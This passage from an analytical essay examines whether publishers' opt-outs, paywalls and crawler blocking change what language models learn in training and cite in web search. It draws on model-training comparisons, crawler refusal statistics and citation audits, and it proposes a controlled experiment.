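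The conditions are easier to meet in smaller languages. State media supply 7.8% of the Belarusian pages in FineWeb-2 and 17.8% of the Uyghur ones, and in both languages nearly 60% of the state media pages come from controlled outlets. If independent reporting on a new law in such a language were closed to crawlers, a model might learn about the law mainly from the government that wrote it. Free official text need not have this effect, though. State media supply a similar share of the Norwegian Nynorsk pages as of the Belarusian ones, but all of it comes from editorially independent outlets.

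## Models trained with and without opted-out text

The most direct way to test whether opt-outs change a model is to train it twice, once on a full corpus and once on the same corpus without the sites that opted out. A Swiss team did this in 2025 and found almost no difference in general knowledge. This is the best evidence so far against a large effect. It bears on the last two links of the chain because the team measured changes in both the corpus and the models' answers. However, the team tested only the models' general knowledge and did not ask them to take sides on law or policy.

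### The data compliance gap

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues define the data compliance gap as the difference in test scores between a model trained on a full corpus and an otherwise identical model trained on a compliant one. They measure it exactly by training both models from scratch. They also use a method that takes less compute, in which they continue training a model already trained on compliant text, either on more compliant text or on a mix that restores some of what was removed.

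The compliant version of FineWeb-Edu leaves out every page from sites that refused any of 11 AI crawlers, or all crawlers, in January 2025. It has 8% fewer tokens than the full version. When both versions were sorted by topic and format, news articles and pages on science and technology made up a smaller share of the compliant version, and personal blogs made up a larger one. The mix otherwise hardly changed.

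Each model had 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than current chatbots have, and was trained on 100 billion tokens. Because the models were trained on equal amounts of text, the comparison tests only the mix of sources. About 8 billion of the full model's tokens would have come from opted-out sites.

Fan and colleagues also trained a third model to see what would happen if all news publishers opted out. They took a list of 1,158 publishers and removed any still in the compliant corpus, which cut its tokens by roughly another 4%.

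| Training corpus | Average of ten benchmarks | WinoGrande only | Average of the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 42.5 | 52.2 | 41.4 |
| Compliant | 42.8 | 57.5 | 41.1 |
| Compliant, without news publishers | 42.6 | 55.2 | 41.4 |

The overall averages differ by no more than 0.3 points, probably by chance. (The ten scores in the last row average 42.75, slightly above the reported figure.) The compliant model leads only because of WinoGrande, a set of puzzles about what a word such as "it" refers to. It is hard to see why losing news and science sites would make a model five points better at such puzzles, so the difference is more likely random variation between training runs. The study had only one model per corpus, so it could not measure that variation.

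Some benchmarks were also too hard to reveal a difference. On CommonsenseQA, which offers five possible answers to each question, all three models scored between 20% and 21%, about what guessing would produce.

Pinocchio, a separate benchmark, groups factual questions by type. One group comes from PolitiFact, a website that checks political claims, and is the study's closest test of law and policy. Scores on these questions did not drop, even for the model trained without news publishers.

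The compliant model also did worse on facts taken from tables and lists, and on statements altered to mislead a model. Fan and colleagues suggest that newspaper articles help models resist altered facts. If they are right, a model trained without newspapers might be more likely to accept a false premise in a question about a bill. But the gaps on this benchmark were smaller in longer training runs.

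Excluding opted-out text hurt performance most clearly in medicine. Using the second method, the team took a compliant model that had already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, with opted-out medical text restored. It scored 63.0 on questions from biomedical research, compared with 61.4 for a model that received only compliant text. On public health and science claims, it scored 46.9, compared with 44.5. Restoring text on other subjects changed these scores by at most 1.1 points.

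Restoring news did not improve the score on questions based on Reuters articles, but this was a very weak test. The restored text came from ten news sites that together hold about a billion tokens, and the team kept it in its natural proportion to a compliant corpus of 4.5 trillion tokens. The restored news would have made up only about one token in 4,500. The medical sites hold about ten times as many tokens as the news sites.

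Medicine may be a better guide to legal commentary than news is, because in both medicine and law a few publishers hold much of the specialist writing and fewer free sites repeat it. But the study can't confirm this, because most legal commentary is behind paywalls and was probably missing from both versions of the corpus.

### Copies that survive the filter

Removing a newspaper's website does not remove all of its text. Fan and colleagues looked for documents that shared a sequence of 50 words with pages from three opted-out sites:

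| Site | Matching documents, full corpus | Matching documents, compliant corpus |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 0.354% | 0.267% |
| Medical Xpress | 0.702% | 0.637% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.539% | 0.348% |

After the filter removed the *New York Times* site, documents that matched the site's text were still three quarters as common as before. The researchers read some of these documents and found that many were republished articles, such as a report on a Google computing laboratory that someone had copied to another site.

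Three quarters is probably an overestimate of how much of the newspaper's reporting survives, because a match can be a single quoted paragraph or a passage that both pages took from somewhere else. For example, Medical Xpress republishes university press releases, and one of the Stack Exchange matches was a verse by Edgar Allan Poe. The same method would match any two pages that quote the same section of a statute.

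Some articles are also copied more than others. One surviving passage came from a billionaire's opinion piece on conservation that a popular entertainment site had quoted. A report on a committee's amendments to a bill seems less likely to be copied so widely.

The team also wrote 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions from *New York Times* articles. The full model got 28.9% right, the compliant model 27.5% and the model without news publishers 27.3%. Fan and colleagues interpret the lower scores as a loss of specific knowledge, but each score has a margin of error of nearly three percentage points, so the differences could be due to chance.

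GPT-4o answered 89.8% of the same questions correctly. The small models' poor scores are therefore due more to their size and limited training than to the filter. A training run of 100 billion tokens covers only about 2% of a corpus that held 4.9 trillion before filtering, so even the model trained on the full corpus was probably never trained on most of the articles.

### Why equal scores leave room for a skew

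No other study has removed the text that real opt-outs cover and compared the resulting models. If opt-outs were keeping models from learning large areas of public knowledge, scores on political claims and recent events should have dropped, especially when news publishers' text was removed. Opt-outs are therefore unlikely to cause one kind of large skew, where a model gives a one-sided account of a widely reported dispute because it never learned the other side's facts.

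Excluding opted-out text could still change what a model emphasizes without reducing what it knows. The two accounts of the imagined bill on regulators' powers differ in emphasis in this way. None of the benchmarks would detect such a skew.

The choice of corpus also limits the result. Removing opted-out sites could change the mix of text more in a corpus with more news and opinion than FineWeb-Edu, such as Dolma.

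Even the "full" corpus lacked the text of sites that already refused Common Crawl's crawler, a gap that Lawenda measured in Slovakia. The experiment therefore measures the effect of deleting pages that Common Crawl had collected, but not the effect of lacking pages that it never collected because of robots.txt or a paywall.

Opt-outs can also affect benchmarks. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised set of short factual questions for testing what models know without search, dropped 809 of 2,664 questions (30.4%) because the pages with the answers belonged to publishers that use AI opt-out controls. A benchmark built this way leaves out many of the facts that a model trained without opted-out text is most likely to lack. The share dropped also suggests that opted-out sites are important sources for obscure facts, even if well-known facts are available elsewhere.

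### Apertus

Apertus, the openly documented Swiss model, was trained with the same kind of filter at full scale. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. The team requested robots.txt files from the million English and million non-English domains that supply the most text, and applied the refusals they found in January 2025 to crawls from 2013 to 2024. If they couldn't retrieve a file, they kept the site's text.

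Before post-training, the smaller Apertus model averaged 56.9 on seven tests of factual knowledge, ahead of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B at 53.2. The larger one averaged 58.9, behind Llama 3.1 70B at 66.7. Opt-outs might hurt large models more, since large models can retain more rare facts. But Apertus and Llama also differ in languages and training methods, and the Apertus team had no time to tune an important training setting at scale. Without a version of Apertus trained with the opted-out text included, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from opt-outs.

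In *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on*, Ibrahim (2026) reported for SWI swissinfo.ch that the original 70-billion-parameter model still trailed open models of similar size, particularly in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Leaving newspapers out of the training data should do little harm to those skills. A likelier cause is that Hernández-Cano and colleagues had not yet given Apertus the extra training that most competitors had, which rewards correct solutions. A newer version, Apertus 1.5, has narrowed the gap with commercial models, according to a company that tested both.

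According to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5*, the Basel news outlet Bajour already uses Apertus to prepare local political news for a daily newsletter. The model's published benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, culture and safety, but not political stance.

A stance test of the finished Apertus chatbot would not isolate the effect of opt-outs, because the team also post-trained it on controversial subjects. Their 11-article Swiss AI Charter draws on constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus-building. Another language model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, scored answers to controversial prompts from 1 to 9 by how well they followed the charter, and the team trained Apertus to favour answers that scored well. A balanced answer on a Swiss referendum might therefore result from the charter, or a slanted one from Qwen's scoring. Researchers could instead test the version released before post-training,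 although such models follow instructions poorly.

The team also filtered its post-training data, removing examples whose licences forbid commercial use or require users to share their results on the same terms. It reports that the average score fell from 0.443 to 0.417 in a trial on the smaller model, but those figures match the results for a single test of social bias in its table. The average of all 13 scores fell from 0.466 to 0.435, and two versions of one knowledge test account for essentially all of that drop. Licences can therefore affect a model at this stage too.

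### Norwegian books and newspapers

To help Norway's government design a payment scheme for authors, the National Library and two universities trained language models with and without copyrighted books and newspapers. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The library obtained some paywalled newspaper text through agreements with media groups, so the experiment also provides some evidence about paywalls.

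The models had 7 billion parameters. The base corpus held 40 billion words from the web, government reports and other sources, and the extended one held 82 billion, about a third of them from publishers' books and newspapers. Both models trained on the same number of tokens, so training repeated the base corpus more often. The researchers also gave copies of the base model further training on particular types of publishers' text, then compared all the models on 28 Norwegian language tasks.

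| Model | Average change from the base model |
|---|---|
| Extended corpus | +6.73% |
| Base, then nonfiction books and newspapers | +6.52% |
| Base, then newspapers | +6.37% |
| Base, then nonfiction books | +3.22% |
| Base, then fiction | −1.40% |

The last four models had more training than the base model, which could account for part of their gains. The extra training can't explain all of the gains, because the fiction model had the same extra training and got worse.

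Newspapers helped in Norway, but removing them made no measurable difference in the Swiss experiment. One likely reason is that publishers supplied a third of the extended Norwegian corpus, while opted-out sites supplied 8% of FineWeb-Edu. Norwegian also has far fewer free pages that could replace a missing newspaper.

The advantage nearly disappeared when de la Rosa and colleagues started from Mistral 7B, a model already trained mainly on English. They suggest that extra text helps less when a model has already been trained on a great deal of text, or that Mistral's training data already included similar material. Post-training on about 5,000 example instructions also seemed to narrow the gap.

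After the results came out, some publishers objected to the use of newspapers that the base corpus had included under an older agreement. The team removed about a billion words and trained new models. In Norwegian too, removing a small amount of text had little effect on the models' skills.

The tasks test for social bias and common misconceptions but not for positions on policy. The consortium is not releasing the models trained on copyrighted text, so outsiders cannot test them for such positions.

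### The missing experiment

To show that barriers change models' positions, researchers would need to train models on corpora that differ only in those barriers. Four versions would separate the main effects:

- **Full:** crawls from before mid-2023, when few sites refused AI crawlers.
- **Compliant:** the same crawls without sites that have since opted out.
- **Compliant without copies:** the compliant corpus with republished text from those sites also removed.
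- **Enlarged:** the full corpus plus paywalled law reviews, legal commentaries and newspaper archives, obtained under agreements like the Norwegian ones.

A fifth version could reweight the remaining text, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest, to see whether that corrects any skew. All the models should train on the same number of tokens and have at least 7 billion parameters, since the 1.5-billion-parameter models could barely answer questions about the news. The researchers should train several models on each corpus from different random seeds, which set a model's starting numbers and the order of its text. They should then post-train every model identically and test it before and after post-training, with search turned off.

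Results also depend on the questions asked. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss voting questionnaire and put 48 real referendums to nine leading ones. The models agreed most with left-wing parties on the questionnaire, but most agreed more with centrist parties on the referendums. Two models voted no on 83% and 94% of the proposals, whether progressive or conservative. The models came from five countries other than Switzerland, so they did not include Apertus.

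A good set of questions would combine general principles, actual bills and writing tasks such as summaries. It should include questions about which public body should hold a given power, because left-right questionnaires can miss such disputes. "Yes" should favour each side equally often, so that a model that tends to say no doesn't appear to have a political lean.

For each question, the researchers would first determine which side the removed text favours compared with the rest of the corpus. A model's score would be the percentage of its answers on that side. If opt-outs affect stance, models trained without the removed text should score lower than models trained on the full corpus.

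The smallest difference between two corpora that the experiment could reliably detect is roughly:

*d* = *t* × √(2(*g*² + *q*²/*N*) / *K*)

Here *N* is the number of questions and *K* is the number of models trained on each corpus. The overall score varies between seeds by *g*, even with unlimited questions, and the answer to a single question varies by a further *q*. The multiplier *t* falls from 3.7 to 3.0 as *K* rises from 3 to 10, for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm. No study has measured *g* and *q* for this purpose, so the table assumes 1 point and 20 points:

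| Models per corpus | 48 questions | 400 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.3 points | 4.3 points |
| 5 | 6.2 points | 2.9 points |
| 10 | 4.0 points | 1.9 points |

Suppose opted-out sites supply 8% of the text on an issue and are 30 points more favourable to one side than the remaining text. Removing them would shift the corpus by 2.4 points. If models' answers moved by the same amount, an experiment with 400 questions and ten models per corpus would probably detect the shift, but one with five models per corpus could easily miss it. If opted-out newspapers supplied 30% of the text on a bill, with the same 30-point difference, the shift would be 9 points, and five models per corpus and 48 questions would be enough to detect it.

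The experiment would take a lot of computing time but is feasible. Each Norwegian model trained from scratch took the equivalent of about 50,000 hours on a single AI chip, so training five models on each of the four corpora would take about a million. Continuing from a shared, partly trained model would take much less, since the Norwegian follow-up runs took between 4,800 and 9,100 hours each. Apertus's developers have published intermediate versions of the model and their filtering tools, which another team could use for this. This approach would probably exaggerate the effect of restoring opted-out text, because the models would be trained on that text last. If their stances still didn't change, that would be fairly strong evidence that opt-outs have little effect on them.

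## Barriers when a model searches the web

A chatbot with web search answers from both what it learned in training and the pages it opens for that question. Its citations are evidence only of what it could find that day, not of what was in its training corpus.

Before Iceland's August 2026 referendum on resuming talks to join the EU, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues tested a public service that answers questions about the EU with Google's Gemini (*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, 2026). Across 287 answers that used web search, Gemini never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and Iceland's most widely used news source. A few days later, they asked the same model the same questions, with a nearly identical prompt but a different format for listing sources, and it cited RÚV 50 times. The model was the same both times, so the first result can't mean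 that RÚV was missing from its training data.

Claims about skew often confuse what a model learned in training with what it finds when it searches the web. *Revealed*, a statement by the British think tank IPPR, reports that the *Guardian* was a source for 58% of ChatGPT's answers to news queries and the *Telegraph* for 4%. The *Guardian* has a licensing deal with OpenAI, and its prominence in search results could come from that deal, from the search engine or from the way IPPR worded its queries. The figures therefore don't show that ChatGPT learned its politics from the left-leaning press.

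Web search can fill a gap left by training or widen it. Suppose a model never learned a law professor's argument about a bill on regulators' powers. If it finds a free copy in a law school's archive, it can use the argument in its answer. If the archive blocks the crawler and the search returns three campaign briefings, the answer may rely on advocacy even more than the training text did. Search therefore helps most when it is blocked from different sources than training was.

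### Separate crawlers, separate refusals

*terms.txt* points out that the rules in a robots.txt file apply to named crawlers rather than to particular uses of a page. Unless a site adds a Content Signal, it can therefore refuse training and allow live search only if a company runs a separate crawler for each. According to Calvano, Anthropic has three crawlers, which correspond to OpenAI's three.

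IPTC gives the most current figures for publishers. These are the shares of 504 publishers that refuse each crawler:

| Company | Training | Search index | Pages fetched at a user's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 38.1% (GPTBot) | 20.0% (OAI-SearchBot) | 24.8% (ChatGPT-User) |
| Anthropic | 37.5% (ClaudeBot) | 19.3% (Claude-SearchBot) | 18.3% (Claude-User) |
| Perplexity | – | 29.7% (PerplexityBot) | 18.7% (Perplexity-User) |

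Publishers refuse OpenAI's and Anthropic's live-search crawlers roughly half to two thirds as often as they refuse those companies' training crawlers. Only 1.2% of publishers refuse Microsoft's bingbot, which collects pages for an ordinary search engine.

Larger news sites block crawlers more often. BuzzStream's *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?* examined 100 leading American and British sites. According to Search Engine Journal's *Most Major News Publishers Block AI Training & Retrieval Bots*, 62% blocked GPTBot, 49% OAI-SearchBot and 40% ChatGPT-User. The headline figure, that 71% block at least one live-search crawler, is probably too high because it counts Claude-Web, which 66% block. The 2024 audit of training data found that Anthropic did not recognise that name.

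Reputable news sites refuse AI crawlers more often than unreliable ones do, and the gap is about as wide for live search as for training. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 45.3% of reputable news sites refused ChatGPT-User in May 2025, up from 1.4% in September 2023. Fewer than 5% of misinformation sites refused any given AI crawler.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 6.5% of the million most visited sites block ChatGPT-User, not far above the 4.0% that block Google's ordinary search crawler. Businesses that want attention rarely block AI search crawlers. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) found that 3 of 569 start-ups' websites blocked any of them. If think tanks and campaign groups also rarely block these crawlers, live search should favour those groups over newspapers for the same reason that training does, but nobody seems to have measured their blocking rates separately.

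### Whether a refusal keeps a source out of answers

Many newspapers that refuse live-search crawlers are still cited in chatbot answers. *Do News Publishers That Block AI Crawlers Get Cited Less Often*, a study by the marketing software company BuzzStream, compared news sites' robots.txt files with how often the sites were cited. About 70% of ChatGPT's citations to the news sites studied went to sites that refuse ChatGPT-User or OAI-SearchBot, and 95% went to sites that refuse GPTBot.

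Refusals may still have an effect. The tracked sites are large and often refuse crawlers, and the study doesn't estimate how often ChatGPT would have cited them otherwise. It also reports the same number of citations, 5,362, for sites that refuse GPTBot and for sites that refuse Google's training crawler, which may be an error.

BuzzStream suggests, as one explanation, that a system may cite a page using only the title and a line or two from search results, without opening the page. An answer about a bill could then cite a paywalled article while relying on its headline. Systems can also get an article's content from copies when the publisher blocks them. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* found that tools cited syndicated and copied versions of articles, and that several seemed to ignore robots.txt.

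The think tank IPPR put 100 news queries to four AI tools. Google's AI Overviews used the BBC in 52.5% of answers and Perplexity cited it in 36%, while ChatGPT and Gemini never used it, according to City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*. Digital Watch's *AI news needs 'nutrition labels', UK think tank says* links the BBC's absence from answers to its restrictions on scraping.

The BBC also blocks Perplexity's crawlers, as Tobitt (2026) notes in *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands*. Publishers can use Google-Extended to refuse Gemini, but AI Overviews draw on Google's ordinary search crawler, which a publisher can't refuse without leaving Google's search results. Goodie, a company that tracks brands in AI answers, audited 105 publishers and concluded that the effect of a refusal depends mainly on which AI companies comply.

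### The same search with a library login

The best evidence that access limits what AI tools find comes from weather science, not law or policy. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) tested how many of 102 articles five AI tools could find. An earlier review had identified these articles, which were published between 1968 and 2023 and contain the phrase "Spanish plume", the name of a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe.

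OpenAI's Codex found the most, with 42. ChatGPT's Deep Research found 40, Gemini's 16, Claude Code 15 and Claude's web interface 7. Together they found 57. These runs didn't control for logins, so they are a poor basis for ranking the models.

A paired test isolated access. The researchers ran Codex and Claude Code twice with an identical prompt, first with no university session and then signed in to the University of Manchester's subscriptions:

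| Tool | Without login | With login |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 42 of 102 | 82 of 102 |
| Claude Code | 15 of 102 | 79 of 102 |

Each condition had only one run, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the gain came from journals on Wiley's platform, where Codex went from 21 to 53 of 62 articles.

The size of the gain partly reflects the task. In 84 of the 102 articles the phrase appears only in passing, so a tool often needed the full text to identify an article as qualifying. Titles and abstracts are more useful to someone looking for the main articles on a topic. The login also opened Web of Science, a subscription index, so it improved the search as well as access to the articles.

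Models also faced barriers other than paywalls. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free a year after publication, but its website blocked Claude Code, which found none of the 11 articles before login. The site did not block Codex, which found 8. One journal's articles from before about 2005 are online only as scanned images, so a search can't match their text.

Al Kalbani and colleagues also checked a claim by Poe and Dryer that AI-written reviews have a "missing middle". Poe and Dryer say the reviews cite a few classics from the 1980s and early 1990s and many articles since 2023, but little in between, because publishers' paywalls block the tools. The test partly supports this claim, as the five tools together found 78% of the articles from 2020 onward and 48% of those from 1995 to 2019, so the middle was thinner but not missing. The benchmark has only four articles from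 before 1995, too few to show whether the tools find older classics more often.

Paywalls also do not explain all of the difference between how often the tools found older and newer articles. After login, Codex found about the same share of articles from before 2000 (72%) as from 2020 onward (74%), which fits Poe and Dryer's explanation. But Claude Code still found a much smaller share of the older articles (39%) than of the newer ones (93%).

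A login would probably help a model less with American law reviews, most of which are free, than with German commentaries or practitioners' treatises. The block on Claude Code may be the closer parallel for American scholarship, because SSRN's protection against scrapers might stop an agent from opening a draft that any person can read.

### A misreported figure for open-access search

Some research tools read the full text of open-access papers only. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the AI Scientist*, describe one such system and attribute the limit to the cost of automated access to licensed journals. As evidence of the harm, they report that AI tools limited to open access found 39.5% of the relevant studies (their sensitivity), compared with 94.5% for traditional searches.

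In *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, Lau and Golder (2025) ran Elicit on the questions of four published health reviews. They didn't test the effect of paywalls. Elicit ranks papers by title and abstract, which are usually free even when the article isn't. It failed to find 91 of the reviews' studies, though 51 of those were open access and indexed in its database. It found another 34 but wrongly screened them out.

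Lau and Golder therefore attribute the missed studies more to how Elicit searches than to what it can access. Their figures are evidence that one tool missed many health studies in early 2025. The library-login test is much better evidence of the effect of paywalls.

### Citations and ownership in 77 countries

*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher and Carley, October 2026) is the largest comparison of news citations with readership. It matched 9,761 news sites to their owners and estimated how concentrated each country's audience is, using the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares. A market of ten equal outlets scores 1,000, and a market with a single outlet scores 10,000.

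Citations from all seven AI systems were more concentrated than readers' visits. In the median country, the concentration index was between 1.23 times (Grok) and 2.08 times (Gemini) as high for citations as for traffic. At Gemini's ratio, a market equivalent to ten equal outlets would become equivalent to about five. Some of this concentration is unavoidable because an answer has room for only a few sources. Nielsen (2026), in *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated than other forms*, reaches a similar conclusion from IPPR's British data.

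Carragher and Carley also found that when people asked questions in a country's own language, 16.7% of the citations to that country's outlets went to state-controlled media, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English. Russia and China account for most of the difference. Waight and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in models' opinions, so search in those languages could reinforce a slant from training.

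The finding is less certain than those percentages suggest. State-controlled outlets received about the share of citations that their traffic would predict (1.01 times). They stood out because commercial outlets of similar size received only 0.61 times their expected share. When each country was weighted equally, the preference for state media was not statistically significant. A separate set of answers to English questions showed no such preference.

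The study doesn't test whether blocking caused these results. Free pages could help state outlets get cited, but so could censorship, which leaves fewer independent outlets to cite.

### Sources on policy questions

The Icelandic audit comes closer to ordinary policy questions than other audits of AI search, and it gives some support to the prediction about advocacy. Five social science students with expertise in EU affairs reviewed 187 of the web-search answers and objected to at least one source in 65 of them (35%). Their most common complaints were that a source was partisan (17 of 77 written comments) or an opinion piece (16). Each judgment came from a single reviewer, and Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers may have held pro-EU views.

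The service had told Gemini to prefer a list of trusted sites and avoid partisan ones. In the later run, the list raised the trusted sites' share of citations only from 12% to 21%. The political lean of the news outlets Gemini cited also changed between runs. Their audiences were to the right of the Icelandic population in the first run and matched it in the later one.

The researchers also had Gemini answer the same questions from a vetted archive written between 2011 and 2013. Reviewers judged that Gemini answered the question 91.5% of the time with web search and 48.5% with the archive. When the archive lacked the material, Gemini usually reported this. Web search therefore filled a gap in coverage, but it also drew on some sources that the reviewers wouldn't have accepted.

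News outlets rank higher among the sources models cite when fact-checking political claims. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested two search-enabled GPT models on claims from the website PolitiFact. The models cited fact-checking sites most, then news outlets, then government sites such as senate.gov. Fact-checking sites came first largely because the claims were taken from PolitiFact, and 44% to 59% of responses linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim.

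The sources in that study tended to be credible and left-leaning, but this isn't necessarily because other sites blocked crawlers. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) reviews research finding that ordinary search engines favour a few popular outlets and somewhat left-leaning ones. An AI system that uses such an engine may have the same biases.

The evidence for the remaining prediction, a tilt toward open-access scholarship, comes from weather science. None of these audits reports what share of citations on policy questions goes to journals, or separates think tanks from other organisations. Citation counts would also miss much of the effect of paywalls, because a system rarely cites an article it never found. This limits what can be concluded from Iceland, where only two of the 77 comments concerned a page that was paywalled or otherwise inaccessible. Measuring how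 much a system misses requires a known list of relevant articles, like the one for the Spanish plume, and no one appears to have built one for a dispute about law or policy.
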